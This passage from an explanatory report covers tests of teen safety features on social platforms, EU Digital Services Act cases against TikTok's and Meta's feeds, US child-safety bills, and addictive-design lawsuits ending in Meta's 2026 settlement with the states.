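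A second study, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, compared four companies. It came from the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of the same two universities. i24NEWS reported in *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* that testing ran from December 2025 to June 2026. The researchers checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically find and use it. They tested ordinary use, teenagers trying to get around a restriction, and adults trying to reach teenagers, but left out parental controls. The failure rates in the table come from Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, and the numbers of failures were calculated from those rates.

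| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| All four | 86 | 51 | 59% |

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, but its figures for the four platforms add up to 50, one short of its stated total of 51. Of the 51 failures, nine features were missing, 34 were broken, and eight worked but were too hard to find or set up. If we count only missing or broken features as failures, exactly half of the 86 features failed.

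Instagram's similar results in 2025 (64%) and 2026 (66%) don't show that nothing had improved, because the two studies used different lists of features and, in 2026, a working tool could fail because it was hard to find. The studies also aren't independent of each other, since Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern, helped lead both. The Heat Initiative, an advocacy group, supported the second study, and its chief executive had already told TIME that Teen Accounts were "absolutely falling flat".

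Meta called the 2026 study "fundamentally flawed", and some of its objections are reasonable. For example, the researchers posted bullying comments between teen accounts and never saw Instagram's prompt to reconsider. Meta replied that the prompt isn't meant to appear when the two users follow each other. The researchers also criticized Instagram for letting an adult reply freely once a teenager had written first. Meta said this was intended. Engadget corrected its article *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* to remove a claim that an Instagram feature had failed to prevent such contact.

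Other findings are harder to dismiss. New York Times reporters replicated many of them, according to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026). Snapchat was still recommending strangers to teenagers nearly a month after the researchers alerted the company. TikTok had removed the harmful search suggestions that the researchers reported, but after a few searches about dieting, its recommendations still filled a test account's page with images promoting extreme thinness.

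Only one in three of the tools meant to curb compulsive use passed the tests. Most of the apps let teenagers dismiss or snooze reminders to stop, which Meta and YouTube said was intended. Even a perfect score on the tests therefore wouldn't show that the harm had fallen.

Edelson thought the best protections were safe defaults, such as private accounts, and removing risky features for the youngest users. TikTok gives children under 13 a version without search or messaging. But LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have been moving from protective defaults toward tools such as parental controls.

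### Less access for outsiders

Journalists and researchers used CrowdTangle, which Facebook had bought in 2016, to see which public posts were spreading. Facebook broke up the team that ran it in spring 2021, before Haugen's documents appeared. The company stopped accepting new users in early 2022 and closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, including how many people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply for access, and most news organizations don't qualify.

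Edelson herself had lost access in August 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of her team at New York University. The team had been collecting political ads through a browser extension that volunteers installed. Facebook said the team was scraping data in breach of its rules and had put users' privacy at risk. Researchers who can't get data from Meta can still run studies with test accounts.

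In October 2021, Facebook also made some internal discussion groups about safety and elections private, so fewer employees could read them. Two former Meta researchers, Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. Meta could have approved that many studies and still had lawyers limit what researchers could ask or record, as it was accused of doing. Outsiders learned what to look for from the publicity, but it may also have made Meta's own research harder for its staff to use.

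### Looser moderation

In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States, relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and limited automatic enforcement mostly to illegal content and severe violations. It also went back to recommending more political content. Zuckerberg said that the company would "catch less bad stuff" but would also remove fewer posts by mistake, which benefits people whose posts Meta had wrongly removed. But changing how strictly Meta moderates posts would not fix a ranking formula that promotes posts because they start arguments.

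### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the hearing at which Haugen testified, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later. Its main provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. A company that knew a feature contributed to such harms would then have a legal reason to fix it, even if the fix reduced use. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

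The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales, but contains no duty of care. It would also require controls for limiting features that encourage compulsive use. Instagram's experience suggests that very few teenagers will use these controls if they have to find them themselves. The bill's sponsors agreed to let states pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care.

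Critics of these bills object to government control over speech. A lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, argued that the state may punish people who misuse a platform but may not redesign a platform where everyone speaks. The duty of care raises this concern most. A company could meet that duty by switching off autoplay, which removes no posts. It could also hide every discussion of eating disorders, including those that help people recover, and this might cost it less.

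The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects the House bill to push platforms toward checking everyone's age, because they would have to work out which users are minors. The Senate bill says it doesn't require age checks. But the Congressional Research Service thinks companies might adopt them under either bill, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

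A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on August 5, 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). On September 30, Senator Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. On November 3, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version. The bill was still not law more than four and a half years after its introduction.

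### What did the disclosure cause?

The disclosure does not seem to have done lasting damage to Meta's business. Revenue was $118 billion in 2021 and fell about 1% in 2022, when Apple's new privacy rules made ads harder to target and TikTok was drawing users away. Duffy estimates that 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue would be more than $12 billion, which implies total revenue above $200 billion. The number of people using at least one of Meta's apps each day rose from 2.8 billion in December 2021 to about 3.6 billion four years later. These figures do not show how much faster Meta would have grown without the scandal, but they give little sign that users or advertisers left because of it.

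Some changes that might look like responses to Haugen's disclosures began before the documents were published. Instagram let users hide like counts in May 2021 and began putting new users under 16 into private accounts by default that July. Facebook started to reduce the weight of comments on political posts in August. Meta was also already winding down CrowdTangle, although the scandal is unlikely to have made it more willing to share data.

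The disclosure probably determined when Facebook paused Instagram Kids, since the pause came two weeks after the Journal's article on teenage girls and months after the attorneys general had objected. It also contributed strongly to the state investigation, and the attorneys general cited the reports on the company's own research when they announced it. Some states might have investigated anyway, but Haugen's documents gave them evidence of what Meta had known and helped them decide what else to demand. Teen Accounts are a less direct result, since Meta launched them after three years of hearings, bills and lawsuits. Many of these drew on the documents, so the disclosure may have mattered mainly by starting that pressure.

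The states' investigation led to a lawsuit in 2023 and to the August 2026 settlement, which would be the first to bind Meta to design terms for its apps across most of the United States. New Mexico, which had already won its own protections in court, was not part of the deal, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). Meta agreed to the terms almost five years after the first articles appeared, and they still needed a court's approval in November. The terms protect users under 18, and by then everyone who had been 13 when the Journal published its first article was an adult.

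## What do EU rules require of recommender systems, and what has enforcement changed?

The European Union already has a law much like the duty of care that the US Congress has yet to pass. Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms to look for and reduce the risks that their designs create, including risks to users' mental health. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises platforms that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

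In 2026 the Commission accused TikTok and Meta of breaking this law through the design of their feeds. These findings are still preliminary, and the companies may reply before the Commission makes a decision or imposes a fine.

### What the law requires

| Article | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender systems, and how users can change them |
| 28 | Take appropriate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security |
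| 34 | Assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Give regulators, and researchers they approve, access to data |

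Articles 27 and 28 cover all but the smallest platforms, and the other articles cover only the very large ones. Profiling means using personal data to predict what someone likes or will do, so a list of the videos most popular across all users would satisfy Article 38.

A company can probably comply with Article 27 by telling users that it considers what they watch and like, without publishing its weights. Articles 34 and 35 go further because they apply to the design itself. A company has to examine the actual and foreseeable effects of its recommender system on minors, public health, and users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission can therefore win by showing that the company assessed a risk badly or that its safeguards don't work, without proving that a feed made a particular person ill. Attributing harm to the design, the second step of the correction chain, is therefore much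 easier for the Commission than for an academic, who has to isolate the effect of ranking.

The duty to assess risks also gives companies less reason to avoid studying harm, because the Commission can fine them for failing to look. Both of the 2026 findings on addictive design include this accusation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the Commission's case, Meta likewise disregarded what it knew about minors' use at night.

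Article 40 could help with the last step, checking whether a repair worked. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures meant to reduce them. In principle, that could include results from companies' own large A/B tests. But a company can ask the regulator to amend a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create security problems.

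### Where self-assessment is weak

The company still decides how to describe a risk and which numbers to use as evidence that the risk is under control. Much depended on those choices in TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines how TikTok dealt with "Concentrated Content", its term for repeated videos on one theme. TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. Comparable admissions by Facebook became public only through Haugen's disclosures.

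TikTok then gave a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell from these ratings how risky the repetition is, or whether it is worse for minors than for adults. TikTok also gave little information about what people see after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme.

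TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is supposed to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence for the medium rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules.

Suppose a teenager's next 200 videos would include 60 about dieting, two of which break the rules. If TikTok removes both, its removal figures look perfect, but the teenager still sees 58 videos about dieting. A measure of dispersion would have to count those 58, or how many came in a row. Isola argues that the law requires such a measure because safeguards must be effective under Article 35. She also criticizes TikTok for judging its user controls by how many people adopt them instead of what they achieve.

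An audit may not solve this, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and the DSA doesn't define how many similar videos are too many.

### How a case proceeds

1. The Commission requests documents and data, interviews people, and may inspect the company's premises. If it suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings.
2. If the evidence supports the suspicion, it sends the company preliminary findings. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators.
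3. The company may offer commitments. The Commission can make them legally binding and close the case without a fine.
4. Otherwise, the Commission can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can add daily penalties if the company doesn't obey.
5. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The DSA sets no deadline for any of this. One completed case against Meta, about how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, took 31 months. Proceedings opened on April 30, 2024, and preliminary findings followed in October 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta's commitments became binding on November 30, 2026, and the company was given four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's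 *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*.

In Meta's case, the deadline for changing the product comes about 35 months after the case began and 17 months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, TikTok would have to change its For You feed around April 2028. One case is a poor basis for a forecast, and TikTok's may well take longer because it would have to change how it chooses videos, while Meta only had to simplify its forms.

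### What the Commission wants TikTok and Meta to change

In February 2026, the Commission said TikTok's endless stream of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and that its screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. On July 10, the Commission told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default on Facebook and Instagram, add effective breaks, and make recommendations less "engagement-oriented".

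On November 6, the Commission turned to the signals that TikTok uses to choose videos. The European Commission's notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes "rabbit holes" in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks TikTok should rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Of these changes, ending the use of viewing time most directly targets a proxy for what users want.

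TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something, so the effect of those requests can wear off. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each diet video that someone watches to the end adds 1 point to TikTok's estimate of their interest, and tapping "not interested" subtracts 10. If someone has watched 30 such videos, a tap lowers their score from 30 to 20, and ten more videos bring it back to 30. If viewing time didn't count, the same tap would take the score from 0 to −10, where it would stay. This is consistent with officials telling reporters that the button stops working after a while. One official said that the button must have a real effect and that the feed must not return to its old recommendations, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

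The change might make many people's feeds worse, because they rarely press any buttons and TikTok would know less about what they like. Explicit preferences also wouldn't protect everyone. A person with an eating disorder may ask for more diet videos, and would then need a limit on repetition despite that request.

### How strong is the case against TikTok?

The Commission hasn't published its evidence in full. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials kept the test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't check the results.

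Such evidence can show that the feed repeats themes and that TikTok's tools don't stop it, but it is less suited to showing how much harm the repetition does. The ranking experiments discussed earlier found no detectable effect on the average user's wellbeing, and TikTok could reasonably cite them in its defense. But the average effect can be too small to detect even when a few users are seriously harmed. If repetition lowered the wellbeing of 1% of users by half a standard deviation (SD) and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.005 SD. By the formula used earlier, a simple experiment would need about 628,000 people in each group to detect that. Articles 34 and 35 suit this kind of harm better than a test based on averages would.

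TikTok may have better evidence of its own. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review that found TikTok had withheld protections against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, was in that group. Comparing the group with other users could show whether the protections work, so the Commission or an approved researcher would have good reason to request the data. But to maintain the control group, TikTok left millions of people without a safeguard it had reason to think they needed.

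TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It responded to the November findings by saying that the Commission had distorted how the platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). Meta also disputes the allegations against it (TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

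Slaughter and May raises a legal objection that courts may take more seriously. The firm questions whether the Commission may force a company to rebuild its product because of "addictive design", which the DSA neither defines nor prohibits. It adds that a less engaging feed could hurt creators, advertisers, and small businesses that find customers there. The DSA's vagueness is partly deliberate, because lawmakers chose to regulate risks instead of listing features that companies could replace with new ones. Article 35 also names adapting recommender systems as a possible remedy, so companies had notice that they might have to change theirs.

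TikTok also says that the Commission is acting too early, because a law aimed at addictive design is coming. But in *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, a summary of its response to a public consultation, the company asks for large platforms to be exempt from new duties under that law if the DSA already covers them. If both arguments succeeded, neither law would require TikTok to change its feed.

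### What has changed in the products

| Company and subject | Preliminary findings | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, reporting and appeals | October 2025 | Binding commitments |
| TikTok, addictive design | February 6, 2026 | No final decision |
| Meta, keeping out children under 13 | April 29, 2026 | No final decision |
| Meta, addictive design | July 10, 2026 | No final decision |
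| TikTok, privacy of minors' accounts | July 24, 2026 | No final decision |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | November 6, 2026 | No final decision |

By then, the Commission had issued preliminary findings in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined the online marketplaces AliExpress and Temu €550 million and €200 million respectively. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, not for how it ranks posts. The November findings were the fifth time the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, but it had never fined the company. TikTok settled a DSA investigation into advertising transparency by agreeing to changes.

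The Commission, which critics call hesitant, replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it would rather improve services than collect fines. By that standard, the settlement with Meta is a modest success. Once Meta carries out its commitments, people will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. They will also be able to give reasons when they appeal against a decision and attach up to three files. These product changes cover every user in the EU, but they don't affect ranking. A separate part of the investigation, into how visible Meta makes political content, continues.

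The feed without profiling that Article 38 requires is a more relevant change, and it is already available to users. But Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026) cites a Politico report in which an official said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. That is lower than most estimates of teenagers' use of Instagram's optional break reminders. An option that so few people use can't have reduced the harm much, though low uptake doesn't show what people want, as with those reminders.

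Enforcement has therefore helped most with the first two steps of the correction chain. TikTok has had to describe the risk of repetition in a public report, and the Commission has traced that risk to a particular signal. But the proceedings over addictive design and rabbit holes have not yet led to a binding change in what the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook are optimized for. TikTok or Meta could still offer such a change to avoid a fine. In February, Isola told Stokel-Walker that the Commission was unlikely to accept minor adjustments, since it had already judged screen-time limits insufficient.

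### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would apply to businesses of every size. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some large cross-border breaches. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

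Article 17 of the proposal would largely require companies to provide an off switch for features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She works for European Digital Rights, a group that campaigns for stricter rules. She notes that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design wanted users to opt in.

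The default setting could matter a great deal. Suppose that having these features off cuts a person's time in an app by 30%. If they are on by default and 2% of users turn them off, average use falls by 0.6%. If they are off by default and 60% of users turn them on, average use falls by 12%, which is 20 times as much. With the features off by default, everyone who likes autoplay can still have it. These figures are invented, but people are reluctant to change settings, as Instagram's own staff expected, which suggests that the real gap would be large too.

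The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament have made the same criticism. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, called the opt-out a "historic mistake", and the Social Democrats want to make non-personalized recommendations the default. That default may also be a mistake, because newest-first feeds showed people more untrustworthy content in the 2020 election experiments.

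The off switch is also hard to reconcile with the case against Meta. In July, the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Four months later, it proposed a law under which an off switch would apparently be enough for most companies. The two laws have different purposes, and a very large platform may create risks that a small shop does not. Still, Meta could cite the proposal to argue that the Commission considers an off switch sufficient. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to bar companies from using the switch as a defense for manipulative design.

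The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026 along with plans for age limits, goes further. It would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" could weaken the rule, because a company might add children's survey answers to its ranking formula but give them so little weight that they hardly ever change which video comes next.

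## What have lawsuits over addictive design changed?

American plaintiffs have no law like the DSA, so they sue under older, more general rules that require companies to design products with reasonable care, warn people of known dangers, and tell customers the truth. By early December 2026, these suits had led to one jury award to a user over addictive design, a series of private settlements, and an agreement that requires Meta to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers in most of the United States.

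### Why plaintiffs attack the design

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after Instagram shows her hundreds of posts about dieting, and her parents sue over the posts, Meta can answer that other people wrote them. The parents have a better chance if they sue over Meta's failure to warn them and over autoplay, infinite scroll and late-night notifications, which they can argue would keep her on the app whatever the posts were about. State attorneys general can also accuse a company of misleading the public about safety. Section 230 is a weaker defense against that claim because it concerns the company's own statements.

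The companies also rely on the First Amendment, which protects a publisher's choices about what to present. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at Berkeley, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit alleging they were designed to addict* (2026) that the first case should never have reached a jury, because all media try to keep people coming back. A television series does this when it ends every episode on a cliffhanger. Plaintiffs can reply that the platforms tailor what they show to each user's past behavior, which a television network doesn't do with its cliffhangers.

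The line between design and content is also less clear than plaintiffs need it to be, because people scroll for hours only if there is content to see. Ranking is especially hard to classify because a recommender system only chooses and orders posts. Plaintiffs who want to avoid Section 230 therefore have a reason to focus on features like autoplay.

Most courts that have ruled so far have let design claims go ahead. In the fall of 2023, state and federal judges in California both refused to dismiss such claims under Section 230, according to *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (Goldman, 2024), a law professor's blog post that strongly disagrees with both rulings. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design and run their own products. In the states'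 federal case against Meta, the judge refused in June to end the suit before trial. In August, a week before the trial began, a court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced.

School districts did worse at first. A California state judge dismissed their claims in 2024, citing Section 230 and a rule that limits negligence suits over purely financial losses. Goldman thought the dismissal was obviously right because students' troubles have many overlapping causes. But the districts had also sued in federal court, and the first district had a trial date there when the companies settled.

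These rulings allow plaintiffs to present their evidence, but they do not establish that the companies are liable. Higher courts may still reject the plaintiffs' legal theory.

### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M. She said YouTube and Instagram had hooked her in grade school and contributed to her depression, distress about her appearance, and suicidal thoughts. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, blamed her home life and the pandemic.

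After more than 40 hours of deliberation, a divided Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube on March 25, 2026. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors found both companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms and in failing to warn users of known risks. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It put 70% of the responsibility on Meta, which owes $4.2 million, and 30% on YouTube, which owes $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal. In June the trial judge rejected their requests to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

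Jurors had to decide whether these companies' negligence had harmed Kaley, not whether Instagram harms the average teenager. The verdict therefore doesn't contradict the research on average effects, which is inconclusive, but it also doesn't show how many other users have a similar case.

The verdict also didn't change either product. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), one juror said the jury had wanted the companies "to feel it", but the jury could only award damages, which a company can pay without changing its app.

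A court in New Mexico has gone further. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. The state's main accusation was that Instagram had become a "breeding ground" for child predators, so the case was more about exploitation than overuse. In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that he compared to air pollution.

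Gioino quotes New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, on the protections his office won in court. They include a ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot conversations with minors and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. Meta had threatened in April to pull its apps out of the state rather than comply with court-ordered changes.

In October, a judge imposed a far larger New Mexico penalty, $25 billion, after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and about its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Meta said it would appeal. The penalty was unrelated to addictive design, and including it would more than double the apparent cost of the addiction cases.

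### Test cases that ended early

Kaley's trial was a bellwether, a test case tried first to show how thousands of similar claims may fare. By early December, no later bellwether trial had reached a verdict.

| Plaintiff | Trial | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | January to March 2026 | Snap and TikTok settled before trial; verdict against Meta and YouTube |
| Breathitt County Schools, federal court | Due in June 2026 | All four companies settled |
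| R.K.C., Los Angeles | Due in August 2026 | Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled; the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta |
| S.J. and K.D.B., Los Angeles | Due to open November 4, 2026 | All four companies settled |

Each case began with the same four defendants, which makes 16 possible verdicts. Juries reached two, 13 ended in settlements, and one plaintiff withdrew.

The last case came closest to a second trial. The plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., aged 16 and 18, blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that they said led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with K.D.B. on October 30, after jury selection had begun, which left Snap as the only remaining defendant. Snap settled three days later, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

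People close to Meta said it had settled for business reasons, which probably include the size of the possible damages. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion. Many plaintiffs would win less or lose, but every further verdict like Kaley's would make it easier for the rest to demand large sums. The Los Angeles Times reported that a Delaware court has ruled that Meta's insurers aren't responsible for damages from these suits, so Meta may have to pay its share itself.

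A settlement also keeps executives off the witness stand. Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been expected to testify in November. Outsiders see fewer internal documents when a case ends early. The terms of Meta's agreement with K.D.B. are confidential, according to The Straits Times' *Meta settles, leaving Snap sole defendant in new social media trial*, so the public can't check whether it included anything besides money.

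Thousands of claims by individuals, school districts and local governments are still pending in state and federal courts, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The next federal bellwether trial is due in February 2027.

### What Meta agreed with the states

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and ended eight days later, the day after Mosseri testified. The states accused Meta of misleading the public about harmful features and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

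News reports give different totals for the settlement because it has two parts. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion under its main agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and over $1 billion to Texas under a separate one. The two total about $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico are in neither agreement.

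The reports also disagree about whether a court has approved the deal. Several attorneys general announced it as "subject to court approval", but the Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment, a court order containing terms that both sides accept, later the same day. That judgment covers the 29 states that had taken the federal case to trial. The other states need their own judgments, and PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that no state receives a guaranteed payment until a court has entered that state's judgment.

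Under the test set out in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the judge had to find the agreement fair, reasonable, equitable, and consistent with law and public policy. She didn't have to find that Meta had broken the law. Meta still disputes the claims, so the settlement gives other plaintiffs no ruling to cite on whether addictive design is illegal.

The table combines the summaries in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

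| Feature | Rule for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Time | Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook; one hour if rivals accept similar terms |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 am; from 10 pm to 7 am if rivals accept similar terms |
| Notifications | Off from 10 pm to 7 am, and from 8 am to 3 pm during the school year |
| Breaks | Pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total |
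| Like counts | Hidden |
| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Personalized feed and autoplay | On by default, with prompts that offer to turn them off |
| Reports of harmful content | Meta must answer 90% within six hours |

The time limit and night block are much stronger than Instagram's earlier reminders because teenagers can't dismiss them and only a parent can lift them. The court order also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, which should make it riskier to advertise a tool that hardly anyone uses.

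The rule on like counts is less clear. According to California's summary, Meta may not display them to users under 18, but according to Massachusetts's summary, Meta must disable them on teenagers' own posts. If the Massachusetts version is right, a 14-year-old will still see how many people liked a celebrity's photo.

How much the limit reduces use depends on how unevenly teenagers use the apps. If three teenagers spend 40, 100 and 200 minutes a day on them, a two-hour limit affects only the third and cuts their combined time from 340 minutes to 260, or by 24%. A one-hour limit affects two of them and cuts the total to 160 minutes, or by 53%. The reductions will be smaller if parents lift the limit or teenagers lie about their age. A teenager who switches to TikTok after reaching the limit may not spend any less time on social media overall.

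It is too early to say that the settlement has corrected the harms. Meta has four to six months to introduce most of the account protections (late December 2026 to late February 2027) and a year to introduce better age checks. An independent auditor will then assess Meta's compliance for five years, but Meta could comply fully even if the required changes do little good.

Meta will also set up an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent, Bracy reports in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. Users who consent may differ from those who refuse. Because the limits end at 18, researchers could also compare users just under 18 with those just over it to see whether the younger ones sleep more or feel better.

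### The terms that depend on TikTok and YouTube

The settlement also tries to address the risk that the first company to remove a harmful feature will lose users to a rival. Meta guarantees about 70% of the money, or $12.7 billion, according to News From The States. It will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night mode and age checks, and each pays the states a matching sum. Half of that $5.3 billion is tied to YouTube's payment and half to TikTok's. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* says the states must also reach a deal with Snap, but other accounts of the payment name only YouTube and TikTok.

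The states have a strong reason to bring in both TikTok and YouTube, because they would then collect $5.3 billion from each of the three companies, or $15.9 billion in all. TikTok and YouTube have little reason to volunteer. Each would have to pay billions and give up some of the time teenagers spend on its platform, and in return it could mainly get an end to lawsuits it may think it can win.

If its rivals refuse to join, Meta saves $5.3 billion and keeps the looser limits, but teenagers can open another app when Instagram shuts them out. On the day of the settlement, Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the conservative think tank AEI, is skeptical that they will and says Meta "sits pretty" for now.

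The one-hour limit therefore probably depends on further lawsuits. Massachusetts already has one pending against TikTok.

### Personalized ranking stays on

Gioino also reports that the child safety group Fairplay praised the night block but was disappointed that Meta may leave recommendation algorithms on by default. Fairplay believes these algorithms connect children with predators and lead them to harmful material. It also thought the settlement relied too much on parents and on nudges to take a break.

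Few teenagers are likely to turn off personalization, since hardly any of TikTok's European users chose the version of its feed that doesn't use profiling. Meta's prompts may work better than a setting that people have to find, but teenagers can ignore them.

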